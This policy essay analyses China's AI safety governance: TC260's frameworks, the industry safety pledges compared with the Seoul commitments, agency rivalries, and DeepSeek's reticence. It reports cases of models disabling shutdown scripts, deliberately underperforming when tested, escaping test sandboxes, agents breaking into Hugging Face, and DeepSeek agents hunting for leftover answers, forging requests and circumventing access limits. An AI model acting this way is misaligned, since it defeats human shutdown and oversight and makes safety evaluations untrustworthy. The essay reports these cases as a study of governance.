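TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. According to SESEC's English edition (2024), its purpose was to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers. The drafters treated loss of control as a future possibility. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that they could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

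In version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, TC260 made the scenario more specific, describing a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, after which AI might gather resources and seek power. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which a later expert commentary on the CAC's website explained as a guard against threats to human survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

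By version 3.0 the drafters were describing things that models had already done. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes an entry on models that take permissions and resources without authorisation in order to finish a task, and that may deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed passage gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script.
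- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

TC260 warns that such behaviour could weaken people's ability to interrupt a model and make safety tests less reliable. The warning applies to China's own pre-launch review, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass it.

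The preface discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each advance speeds up the next. TC260 writes that AI already shows this kind of "self-acceleration", and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed humans' ability to predict and control them. American developers express a very similar worry when they write about superintelligence.

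However, these passages are a small part of a long document. TC260's list of risks also covers invented answers, badly labelled training data and foreign export controls on chips. The document's opening principles make innovation the "first priority". They also call for research into rules on catastrophic risk that countries could agree on, but don't propose any.

Sources differ on when version 3.0 appeared. Lee's essay links its remark about the CAC's latest framework to a Chinese news item whose web address is dated 1 September. But *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), from 新华网, the state news agency Xinhua's website, repeats the CAC's announcement, which dates the release to 14 September, at the opening ceremony of national Cybersecurity Week. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) also places it at that ceremony, in Jinan. The CAC's date is the one to use, and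 the earlier news item may concern a different document.

### What the framework asks of developers

Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework gives companies the main responsibility for safety. Companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央广网. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the experts interviewed for the report, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

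TC260 also wants safeguards to depend on risk, which it would grade by how intelligent a system is and where and how widely people use it. The review before launch treats all models alike. If regulators adopted this grading for that review, more capable models could face harder tests.

Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told China Central Television that the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow. Developers can therefore currently ignore it without breaking the law. They may still treat it as a hint about future rules, because it was prepared under the CAC's guidance.

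Officials also admit that some necessary tests are missing. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a CAC technical centre, told the broadcaster that China still needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. In January 2026, CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, had described the industry as urgently needing an overall framework for action. A company that wanted to do what the state asks would therefore have found plenty of general advice but few agreed methods.

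The CAC and other agencies went further on agents in their joint guidelines of May 2026, which name "operational loss of control" as a risk and tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines also leave the final decision with the user. They are more practical than the framework's scenarios, but it is not obvious what would count as failing to comply with an instruction to improve.

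### The AI law that has not arrived

A general AI law could turn this advice into legal duties. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the authorities shelved it in 2025. Regulators continued to write narrow rules for one technology or use at a time, such as those on labelling and companion chatbots. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, calls this a "small-incision" approach.

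Chinese officials have since returned to the idea of a broader law. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, said at a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into wider AI legislation. Late in the year, the authorities announced legislation for the full life cycle of AI. Unlike the existing review, a law with that scope could apply to a model during training or internal use. But developers cannot learn from the announcement alone which dangerous capabilities to test for.

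In the meantime, the courts put some pressure on AI companies. Sacks (2026), in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, a *Financial Times* essay translated into Arabic, reports that the Supreme People's Court decided in September that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property. Liability gives companies a reason to test their systems. It may also give their lawyers a reason to withhold worrying test results, although no Chinese developer has given this as an explanation for saying little publicly.

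### Chen Yixin starts from political security

Chen Yixin, the security minister, published his essay in a CAC-affiliated magazine on 13 September, the day before version 3.0 came out. It lists six categories of risk, with political security first, and Lee calls the list an unusually comprehensive public account from the security apparatus. According to Sacks, Chen portrays AI as a weapon of cognitive warfare that directly threatens China's political system and ideology.

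The Straits Times reports that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Lee summarizes his remedies as stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. None of these would have DeepSeek or Moonshot test its own models for dangerous capabilities, and none would slow development.

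Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, likewise treats China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the Party's need to preserve its control. This reading fits Chen's essay well but the framework less well, because a model that disables its own shutdown script is a problem for any government. Sacks makes a similar objection to Western commentators who think China cares only about protecting the Party. Her main example is a CAC-linked report on frontier risks from September 2026, which covers catastrophic loss of control of superintelligence and calls for evaluations before deployment.

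### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker article. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026). The Chinese phrase (智能爆发) is a little ambiguous, and some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

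Carnegie analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. As jacquesthibs points out, others may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The article does not call for slowing down.

In 2025, TC260's framework had already described a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, and the commentary on the CAC's website had mentioned human survival. The *Qiushi* article therefore brought an idea from technical regulators to Party officials, which affects what those officials feel able to discuss. The article does not show that anyone had decided to regulate companies differently.

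Other Party publications had discussed the subject earlier in the year, and did not agree with one another:

- In January, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), in the *People's Daily*, presented a conversation between one of the newspaper's commentators and the AI scientist Yi Zeng about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence.
- In June, Yang Jianlei argued in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), from the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts*, that AI is a tool and that panic about machines replacing humans comes from misunderstanding it. He warned that such confusion could lead to strategic mistakes.
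- In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a commentator writing as Zhong Yan in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), on *Qiushi*'s website, reported a growing view that loss of control is a real risk. Zhong asked the world's leading AI companies to be prudent and install guardrails, and blamed the American government for paying too little attention to safety.

These documents show that superintelligence is a permissible subject, but they leave unclear whether the Party regards fear of it as foresight or as a mistake. Xi Jinping's statement in July that AI should "always remain under human control" is compatible with both views. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which is probably a fair account of the middle position.

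The leaders' meetings added little detail. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of the meeting was short, according to jacquesthibs.

### Ministries with different jobs

The messages are mixed partly because different agencies want different things from AI. Lee puts the CAC and the Ministry of State Security on the side of control. The National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) are on the side of speed. Both are central to the "AI+" initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. The initiative aims for adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

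Such targets reward officials for getting people to use AI. An official responsible for reaching 70% by 2027 gains little if a domestic developer announces that its agents sometimes escape test environments. The same announcement might help the CAC argue for stricter rules. A company has to deal with both sets of officials and cannot easily tell which reaction would prevail.

The division is imprecise. MIIT helped issue the labelling rules, and in July 2026 it began work on its own safety benchmark. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the CAC's filing standard. Its main dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Loss of control is not among them, so MIIT seems to have followed the CAC's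 idea of safety more closely than the framework's.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence over advanced AI. If so, a new passage on loss of control may partly reflect competition between agencies. The CAC may still be sincere, but the passage would be weaker evidence that the whole government shares the concern.

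### Does the state speak for the companies?

The published texts show directly that the Chinese state discusses loss of control, in some detail by September 2026. They also show that TC260 leaves the main responsibility with companies. They contain no instruction for developers to leave the subject to the government. The idea that companies stay quiet because the state speaks for them is an inference from the state discussing the subject while companies say little about it.

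This inference is fairly weak, because government documents serve a different purpose from a company's. TC260 can warn that models may deceive their evaluators, but readers do not learn whether DeepSeek's latest model does so or what DeepSeek would do about it. Even the examples in version 3.0 come from industry reports about unnamed models, and the break-in to real systems closely resembles the one OpenAI disclosed in July. Chinese regulators writing about frontier risk appear to depend on what foreign companies disclose, because domestic developers publish so little for them to cite.

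The other possible explanation is that companies are waiting to learn what they may say. It explains more of the pattern, but it also rests on inference. No known rule forbids a developer from publishing a dangerous-capability evaluation, and no executive at the four companies has publicly blamed official uncertainty. The case for it is that official texts differ on how seriously to take the danger, ministries have conflicting goals, and China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" in September. A Chinese company that warned about its own models that month could have seemed to agree with the Americans.

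The dates weaken the explanation that companies were unsure of the official line. A CAC-guided document had included an explicit loss-of-control scenario since September 2024, and the *People's Daily* was discussing superintelligence by January 2026. Companies could have repeated that official language, or published a modest plan for keeping people in control of their systems, at little apparent political risk. Uncertainty about the official line therefore explains the absence of alarming test results better than it explains the absence of any safety framework.

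## The December 2024 industry safety commitments

Leading Chinese developers have jointly made one set of public safety commitments. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed six Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The companies promised safety teams, testing and more openness, but they did not promise to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous.

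### Who organised the pledge and who signed

The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body with close ties to the government, launched the commitments. CAICT, a state research institute that also assesses models, provides the alliance's secretariat. Yu Xiaohui heads CAICT and is also the alliance's secretary-general, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site. CAICT belongs to MIIT, the industry ministry, which is trying to spread AI through the economy. The pledge therefore came from a different part of the state than the CAC, which reviews chatbots.

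According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, the alliance's working groups produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might therefore sign the 2024 pledge partly to influence later rules, or because its absence would look bad to the ministry.

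The English list in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents, gives the companies' legal names, some of them oddly translated. "Beijing DeepQuest", for example, is DeepSeek. Under their usual names, the 17 are:

- the model startups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- the internet companies Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine) and Ant Group;
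- the older AI and software companies SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and 360;
- Huawei, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu signed the commitments, but Moonshot did not. Five more companies had joined by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is a leading model developer. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in its January 2026 report.

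### How the commitments compare with Seoul

The British and South Korean governments had obtained similar promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 original signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and one Chinese company, Zhipu. Singer says the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not.

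The two sets of promises cover much of the same ground.

| Subject | Chinese companies, December 2024 | Companies at Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | A designated leader, a specialised team, and risk management from development to deployment | Internal accountability, with assigned roles and resources |
| Testing | Red-teaming before each release or update | Red-teaming for severe and novel threats |
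| Data | Protection against poisoned training data; encryption of operational data | No comparable detail |
| Infrastructure | Monitoring, penetration tests and a plan for incidents | Cybersecurity, especially for unreleased model weights |
| Transparency | Capabilities, limits and risks, through model documents or service agreements | Capabilities and limits, plus a published safety framework |
| Research | Risks from agents and robots, with findings shared publicly | Research on risks to society |
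| Limits on risk | "Realistic safety risk baselines" | Thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable |
| Stopping | No promise | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds |

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. At Seoul, companies promised to red-team their models for severe threats. The Chinese companies agreed to prioritize testing a large model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A medical chatbot that invents a dose would fail such a test. Under this wording, a company could also test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, but it could skip that test and still claim to have kept its promise.

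The Chinese companies went further in some respects. Singer notes that they made more comprehensive promises on data and infrastructure, and that their pledge to adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" has no counterpart in the Seoul commitments. This pledge matters for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release open-weight models. But it leaves each company to decide what is appropriate, including whether any test result would be bad enough to keep the weights private.

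### Baselines and thresholds

The Seoul signatories agreed to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to publish a framework for staying below it. In extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, says that companies from China, which can only mean Zhipu, accepted this condition.

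The Chinese wording nearest to a capability threshold is the promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines". The original phrase, 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, more literally means *anquan* risk baselines "that fit actual needs". In computer security, a baseline is usually a minimum set of protections that every system should have. A company can meet a baseline by installing a content filter and encrypting its data, without setting a threshold for how capable at biology a model would have to be before the company withheld it.

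CAICT uses "baseline" in two senses. Its January 2026 report recommends a security baseline at the design stage, meaning common requirements for choosing and building a model. Elsewhere it uses the word for OpenAI's practice of deploying only models that OpenAI rates as medium risk or lower. A signatory could therefore interpret the promise as a call for real thresholds, and CAICT would probably welcome that. But the companies never said what they would do if a model exceeded a baseline, beyond outlining ways to reduce the risk.

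Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted AI to strengthen the economy and worried about the lasting effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible because a ministry's own institute drafted the pledge. Zhipu accepted red lines at Seoul and still signed the domestic pledge seven months later, so their absence from the pledge does not show that Chinese companies are unable to accept them.

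### Do Chinese and Western companies mean the same thing?

Singer reads the pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus among leading AI developers in both countries" about the need for safeguards. Singer's main evidence is that the pledge shares its structure and some of its exact wording with the Seoul commitments. Singer also sees a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international idea, in the Party's own vocabulary, before joining the international effort. In 2023, for instance, China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on AI risk.

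Alex Colville of the China Media Project calls this an "imagined convergence". Colville says foreigners should interpret the pledge's promise of red-teaming through the CAC's 2025 standard, where the term refers to the bank of at least 2,000 questions that puts violations of socialist core values first. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to that standard. Colville also asked models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave official statements instead, while Alibaba's suggested some programmes and also promoted the government's work.

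The chatbots' answers are good evidence of political control, which Singer does not deny. They are weaker evidence about the pledge, because a company can censor answers about Uyghurs and also test whether its model helps people build weapons. The link to the CAC's standard is suggestive but indirect. MIIT's institute drafted the pledge, and the pledge does not mention socialist values. The companies that helped write the standard had to pass the CAC's review anyway, so their participation does not prove that they meant the same thing by "red-teaming" in the voluntary pledge as in the standard.

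CAICT's later explanation of the Chinese term, 红队测试, partly supports both readings. Its January 2026 report describes a professional team that plans attacks from an attacker's point of view and tries to make a model leak information, evade ethical norms or cross "bottom lines and red lines". This is considerably closer to the Western meaning than a fixed list of questions would be. But CAICT also uses "bottom lines and red lines" when discussing legal compliance, and its description of red-teaming does not mention weapons or loss of control.

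The report discusses tests for models that deceive their developers, including ways to uncover hidden chemical and biological capabilities. All of its examples come from foreign organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British company that tests for deception. Its advice on deciding which risks are acceptable also uses a foreign company, OpenAI, as the example for frontier risk, while the example for red lines is Alibaba, with its compliance requirements on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.

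The word *anquan* cannot settle the dispute because it can mean either "safety" or "security". The Chinese title used only *anquan* in both 2024 and 2025, but the organisers used "Safety Commitments" in the English title the first year and "Security and Safety Commitments" the second. A translator for ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* used both words, separated by a slash. In December 2024, the signatories named bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots as harms. The last of these could equally mean an AI that resists its operators or a warehouse robot that behaves erratically.

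The alliance's own tests are similarly mixed. Its 2024 safety benchmark dealt mostly with content security, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) found that it included questions about hazardous chemicals and hostility towards humanity. CAICT also published reports that year on loss of control and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. A later Carnegie paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), notes that Chinese institutes test for risks ranging from outputs that harm China's image to advice on dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear.

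Singer's reading therefore fits the people who wrote the pledge better than the companies that signed it. CAICT's researchers clearly follow Western work on frontier risk and want Chinese companies to learn from it, but there is much less evidence that the companies do. After a major AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) described Chinese frontier labs as generally treating safety as a compliance obligation and showing little independent research interest in it. Several people its researchers met blamed American chip restrictions for leaving labs with fewer resources for testing.

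### The 2025 version and the disclosures

CAICT tried to make the pledge more specific. It asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluation. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as examples. A company that followed these examples closely would have produced a frontier safety framework.

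The results appeared in July 2025. CAICT reports that 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out the commitments, and that a public website lists 43 practices, covering safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming and emergency response. If each practice belongs to one company, the companies average fewer than three practices each for six commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the disclosures "relatively generic", with little detail about what individual companies do.

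On 26 July, at that year's conference in Shanghai, CAICT and other institutions released a revised text under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The revised text left the first five commitments largely unchanged, added one on international cooperation, and rewrote the one on frontier research, which now includes a promise to prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios".

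Concordia AI observes that the drafters did not define these scenarios and that they removed the references to agents and robots. They also removed the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the signatories had come to mentioning loss of control. The new text is therefore stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control. Yu Xiaohui warned at the same event that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, and the drafters may have had those dangers in mind.

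DeepSeek's position in 2025 is disputed. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) says the company was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. A reader replied beneath the article that the second round was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had disclosed in July how it was carrying out the original pledge. The Chinese announcement partly supports the reader, because it presents the new text as an initiative of the association's members and lists no companies. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had abandoned the pledge.

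CAICT said in July 2025 that it would use disclosures and testing to put the commitments into practice. Six months later, its report still described independent testing of the companies' claims as something the industry could do in future. Neither set of commitments has a penalty for companies that break them, but the Seoul signatories at least had a deadline for publishing their frameworks, the Paris summit of February 2025.

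Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that compliance with the Seoul commitments was uneven worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. The Future of Life Institute judged in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) that two American signatories, Anthropic and xAI, had substantially implemented their frameworks by November 2025, but it relied on the companies' own survey answers. It could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

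### Which promises an outsider can check

Many of the Chinese promises concern companies' internal practices. An outsider could confirm that Alibaba has a safety team if the company described one, but not whether that team can delay a launch. Promises to encrypt data and protect servers are even harder to check, because outsiders usually learn about a company's defences after a breach.

The companies promised to test models before release and to define risk baselines, but they did not promise to publish the test results or disclose the baselines to anyone. The lack of published results that SemiAnalysis found therefore does not prove that the signatories failed to test their models. The Seoul signatories did promise to publish the document equivalent to the risk baselines, so critics can say with confidence that Zhipu has not done so.

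Transparency is the easiest of the Chinese commitments to check, because model documents and service agreements are public. But the standard is low. A company could argue that it had informed the public of "potential risks" by warning users that its chatbot sometimes gives wrong answers. The documents for DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max report no tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks, and even this does not clearly breach the commitment.

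Companies also promised to share their safety research, and some of it is easy to find. In January 2025, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy published a paper on using debate between strong models to help a weaker model supervise a stronger one, a problem that bears directly on controlling superintelligence. The paper appeared within weeks of the pledge, though, so the researchers had probably begun the work before Alibaba signed.

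### Speaking as a group

The companies made their promises to a foreign audience as well as a domestic one. Although Lee links to a Chinese WeChat post, the organisers released the original pledge in both Chinese and English, and they printed the 2025 version with an English translation under each paragraph. They also adjusted the message for the 2025 text, whose Chinese introduction describes self-discipline as a way to gain the trust of society (社会信任), while the English one refers to "the trust of the international community".

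The thresholds and test results are missing in Chinese too, so language is a poor explanation for their absence. A better explanation, given the pledge, is that the companies prefer to speak as a group through a body close to the government. Each company can join Huawei and China Mobile in endorsing wording drafted by a state institute, without revealing whether its own model is more dangerous than a competitor's. DeepSeek signed the pledge even though it rarely comments publicly on anything.

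Zhipu also made a more demanding promise outside China, in English and alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, but had not kept it two years later.

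## DeepSeek and the habit of saying little in public

DeepSeek avoids publicity more than most AI companies, so if a general habit of saying little explains the labs' silence about superintelligence, it should explain DeepSeek's. The company joined 16 others in the 2024 safety commitments, but it seldom comments publicly by itself, even on its fundraising. But it also publishes long, detailed technical papers, which a company that merely disliked attention would not need to do.

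### What DeepSeek publishes and what it keeps back

DeepSeek gives away the weights of its models. People have downloaded them more than 75 million times from Hugging Face, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. The company also explains how it builds them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers the training stages, the reward system and even some methods that failed. In January 2026, almost a year after the first version, the company posted a second whose file was about two-thirds larger.

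DeepSeek is less open about what goes into its models. *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025) points out that the company had released no training code, so outsiders could not verify which hardware it had used. When DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, it did not disclose which processors it had used to train the model (The Standard, 2026).

DeepSeek also says little about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company four points on the first fifteen indicators, which concern data. DeepSeek received credit for explaining how it uses machine-generated data and how it filters data, but none for disclosing its largest data sources or the pay of the people who produce data. A user on the code-sharing site GitHub had asked for the name of DeepSeek's web crawler, and nobody answered.

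### Liang Wenfeng's few statements

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely gives interviews. The two best known, with the Chinese outlet Waves in 2023 and 2024, were about original research, open source and hiring. Neither was about how to keep very capable AI under control. Liang's comments to investors in May 2026 became public only through press reports, which were about the goal of reaching artificial general intelligence.

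Liang continued to stay away from journalists after he became famous. At the start of March 2025, about a month after R1 shook the stock market, his only recent public presence was as one of 15 co-authors on a technical paper, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025). The same article carried a state television picture of him meeting Xi Jinping.

DeepSeek even uses research papers to answer accusations. After critics suggested that R1 had learned by copying its rivals' output, the company's researchers used documents accompanying the peer-reviewed R1 paper to deny that the model's success depended on this, as Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

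DeepSeek made at least one exception in late 2025, when it warned of social upheaval from AI in its first public appearance in almost a year, according to TechCentral's *China’s DeepSeek warns of social upheaval from AI*. So the company is willing to discuss AI's effect on society in public. But the warning doesn't commit it to anything. If DeepSeek published a frontier safety framework, outsiders would know what to expect of its next model.

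### Where the low profile comes from

Chinese technology executives have good reasons to avoid prominence. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators in October 2020. Within days, the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Ma's financial company, and the following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. In July 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi just after the company listed in New York.

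Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that founders learned from such cases to know their place. Ma stayed out of public view for five years, by Wang's count. More recently, the authorities barred executives of the Chinese AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, and eventually blocked the deal.

These penalties are well documented, but their connection to silence about superintelligence is an inference. Ma had criticised regulators, Didi had listed abroad, and Manus had tried to sell itself to an American company. None of them was punished for publishing a safety test. The nearest case in Wang's essay is that of Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who had criticised facial recognition and a proposed national online identity system. The authorities deleted posts by Lao and suspended the professor's account. But criticising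 state surveillance is much more sensitive than warning that a model might escape its developers.

Wang quotes no AI executive who admits to keeping quiet out of fear. That is weak evidence against the theory, because a frightened executive would be unlikely to say so.

Chinese executives also gain less by arguing about society's future. OpenAI publishes proposals for industrial policy, and Anthropic publishes scenarios for global AI leadership, partly because American companies can hope to influence government policy. In China, Wang writes, the state decides what AI is for and what limits apply to it. When interviewers ask Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, why the company builds humanoid robots, he always answers that it makes money.

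DeepSeek had even less to gain because for years it had no outside investors to impress. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the hedge fund High-Flyer owned DeepSeek, which had plenty of cash and wanted outside money mainly to keep rivals from poaching its researchers. Technical papers also help DeepSeek keep researchers, since they show engineers that it does interesting work and credits the people who do it. A paper about the danger of its models would probably attract fewer engineers.

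Liang was known for keeping a low profile as a student and later as a hedge fund manager, so the campaign that began in 2020 cannot be the only reason DeepSeek says little in public. Prominent Chinese executives also sometimes discuss frontier risk. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, publicly wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that worried American developers. Xu suggested that Chinese companies might need to speed up to "feel the risks", a conclusion unlikely to offend officials who want faster development.

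### The private tests and the R1 safety report

The first signs of unpublished safety work at DeepSeek appeared in 2025. In July, CAICT released evaluations of 15 Chinese models, including two from DeepSeek. It rated two of the 15 as high risk and nine as medium risk, but left most of the results anonymous, according to ChinAI. So the public could not tell from the ratings how DeepSeek's models had done.

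In September, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had also evaluated its own models for frontier risk. DeepSeek released none of the results. Chang and Hsiao write in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the report cited unnamed sources, that the evaluation's scope and timing were unclear, and that DeepSeek did not comment. A less reliable account from the cryptocurrency site MEXC adds that the tests focused on self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities.

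That same month, DeepSeek published a different set of safety tests. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, on 17 September 2025, about eight months after the model's release. In a short safety statement, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning ability made such plans more workable, and that users could train away a public model's protections.

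The supplement to the *Nature* paper contains a much longer safety report. DeepSeek's staff divided unsafe content into 28 categories and wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each. They then translated the questions into English, for a total of 1,120 across both languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers.

On its own, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, compared with 22.0% for GPT-4o and 9.0% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek then added a risk control system, in which a keyword list flags suspicious conversations and a second model reviews them. Unsafe answers fell to 8.5%, while refusals rose from 5.6% to 27.3%.

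DeepSeek published these unflattering numbers voluntarily, so fear of embarrassment cannot fully explain what it withholds. But the 28 test categories, which include pornography, discrimination, cybercrime and marriage ethics, resemble those in China's pre-launch review, and none covers loss of control. Both the tests and the review assess only a model's responses to prompts.

If the newspaper's sources were right, DeepSeek had results from both content safety tests and frontier tests by the end of September 2025, but had published only the content results. It may have run the frontier tests too late to include them in the paper, but it could have added the results to the longer preprint in January or released them separately. Peer review probably encouraged DeepSeek to write the safety report, since the company had launched R1 without one.

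Sarah Sun, who directs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, has a commercial explanation for the difference between countries. According to Chang and Hsiao, she says American companies publish risk assessments partly to help raise money, while Chinese companies avoid the subject because regulators and investors there are reluctant to accept a model that looks risky. This would explain why DeepSeek published its content test results, which the regulator expects, and kept its other test results private.

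### Agents that looked for the answers

In September 2026 DeepSeek published a paper about its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it trains and tests AI agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a system that can run more than 380,000 sandboxes at once. Liang is the last listed author. The paper lists seven properties that make agent training and testing hard to support, including that "Agent execution is untrustworthy."

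Thorbecke cited that word in an October newspaper column as a sign that Chinese companies know about the risks. In the paper, it has a narrower meaning. The engineers explain that agents may corrupt files, use up resources or interfere with other tasks, so the system needs access controls. They do not discuss superintelligence or ask whether people should build more capable agents.

Huang and colleagues describe worrying incidents with AI agents. Some agents searched parts of the system for leftover answers to their tasks, and some tried to forge requests from users. After DeepSeek restricted their access, one agent tried to get around the restriction and damaged a file system badly enough to shut it down. Huang and colleagues note that other failures came from ordinary mistakes.

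In an infrastructure paper, DeepSeek gives examples of its agents trying to bypass controls to finish a task. This is direct evidence from a Chinese developer, but a safety researcher might not think to look for it there. TC260 describes the same kind of behaviour in its 2026 framework, using examples from unnamed models.

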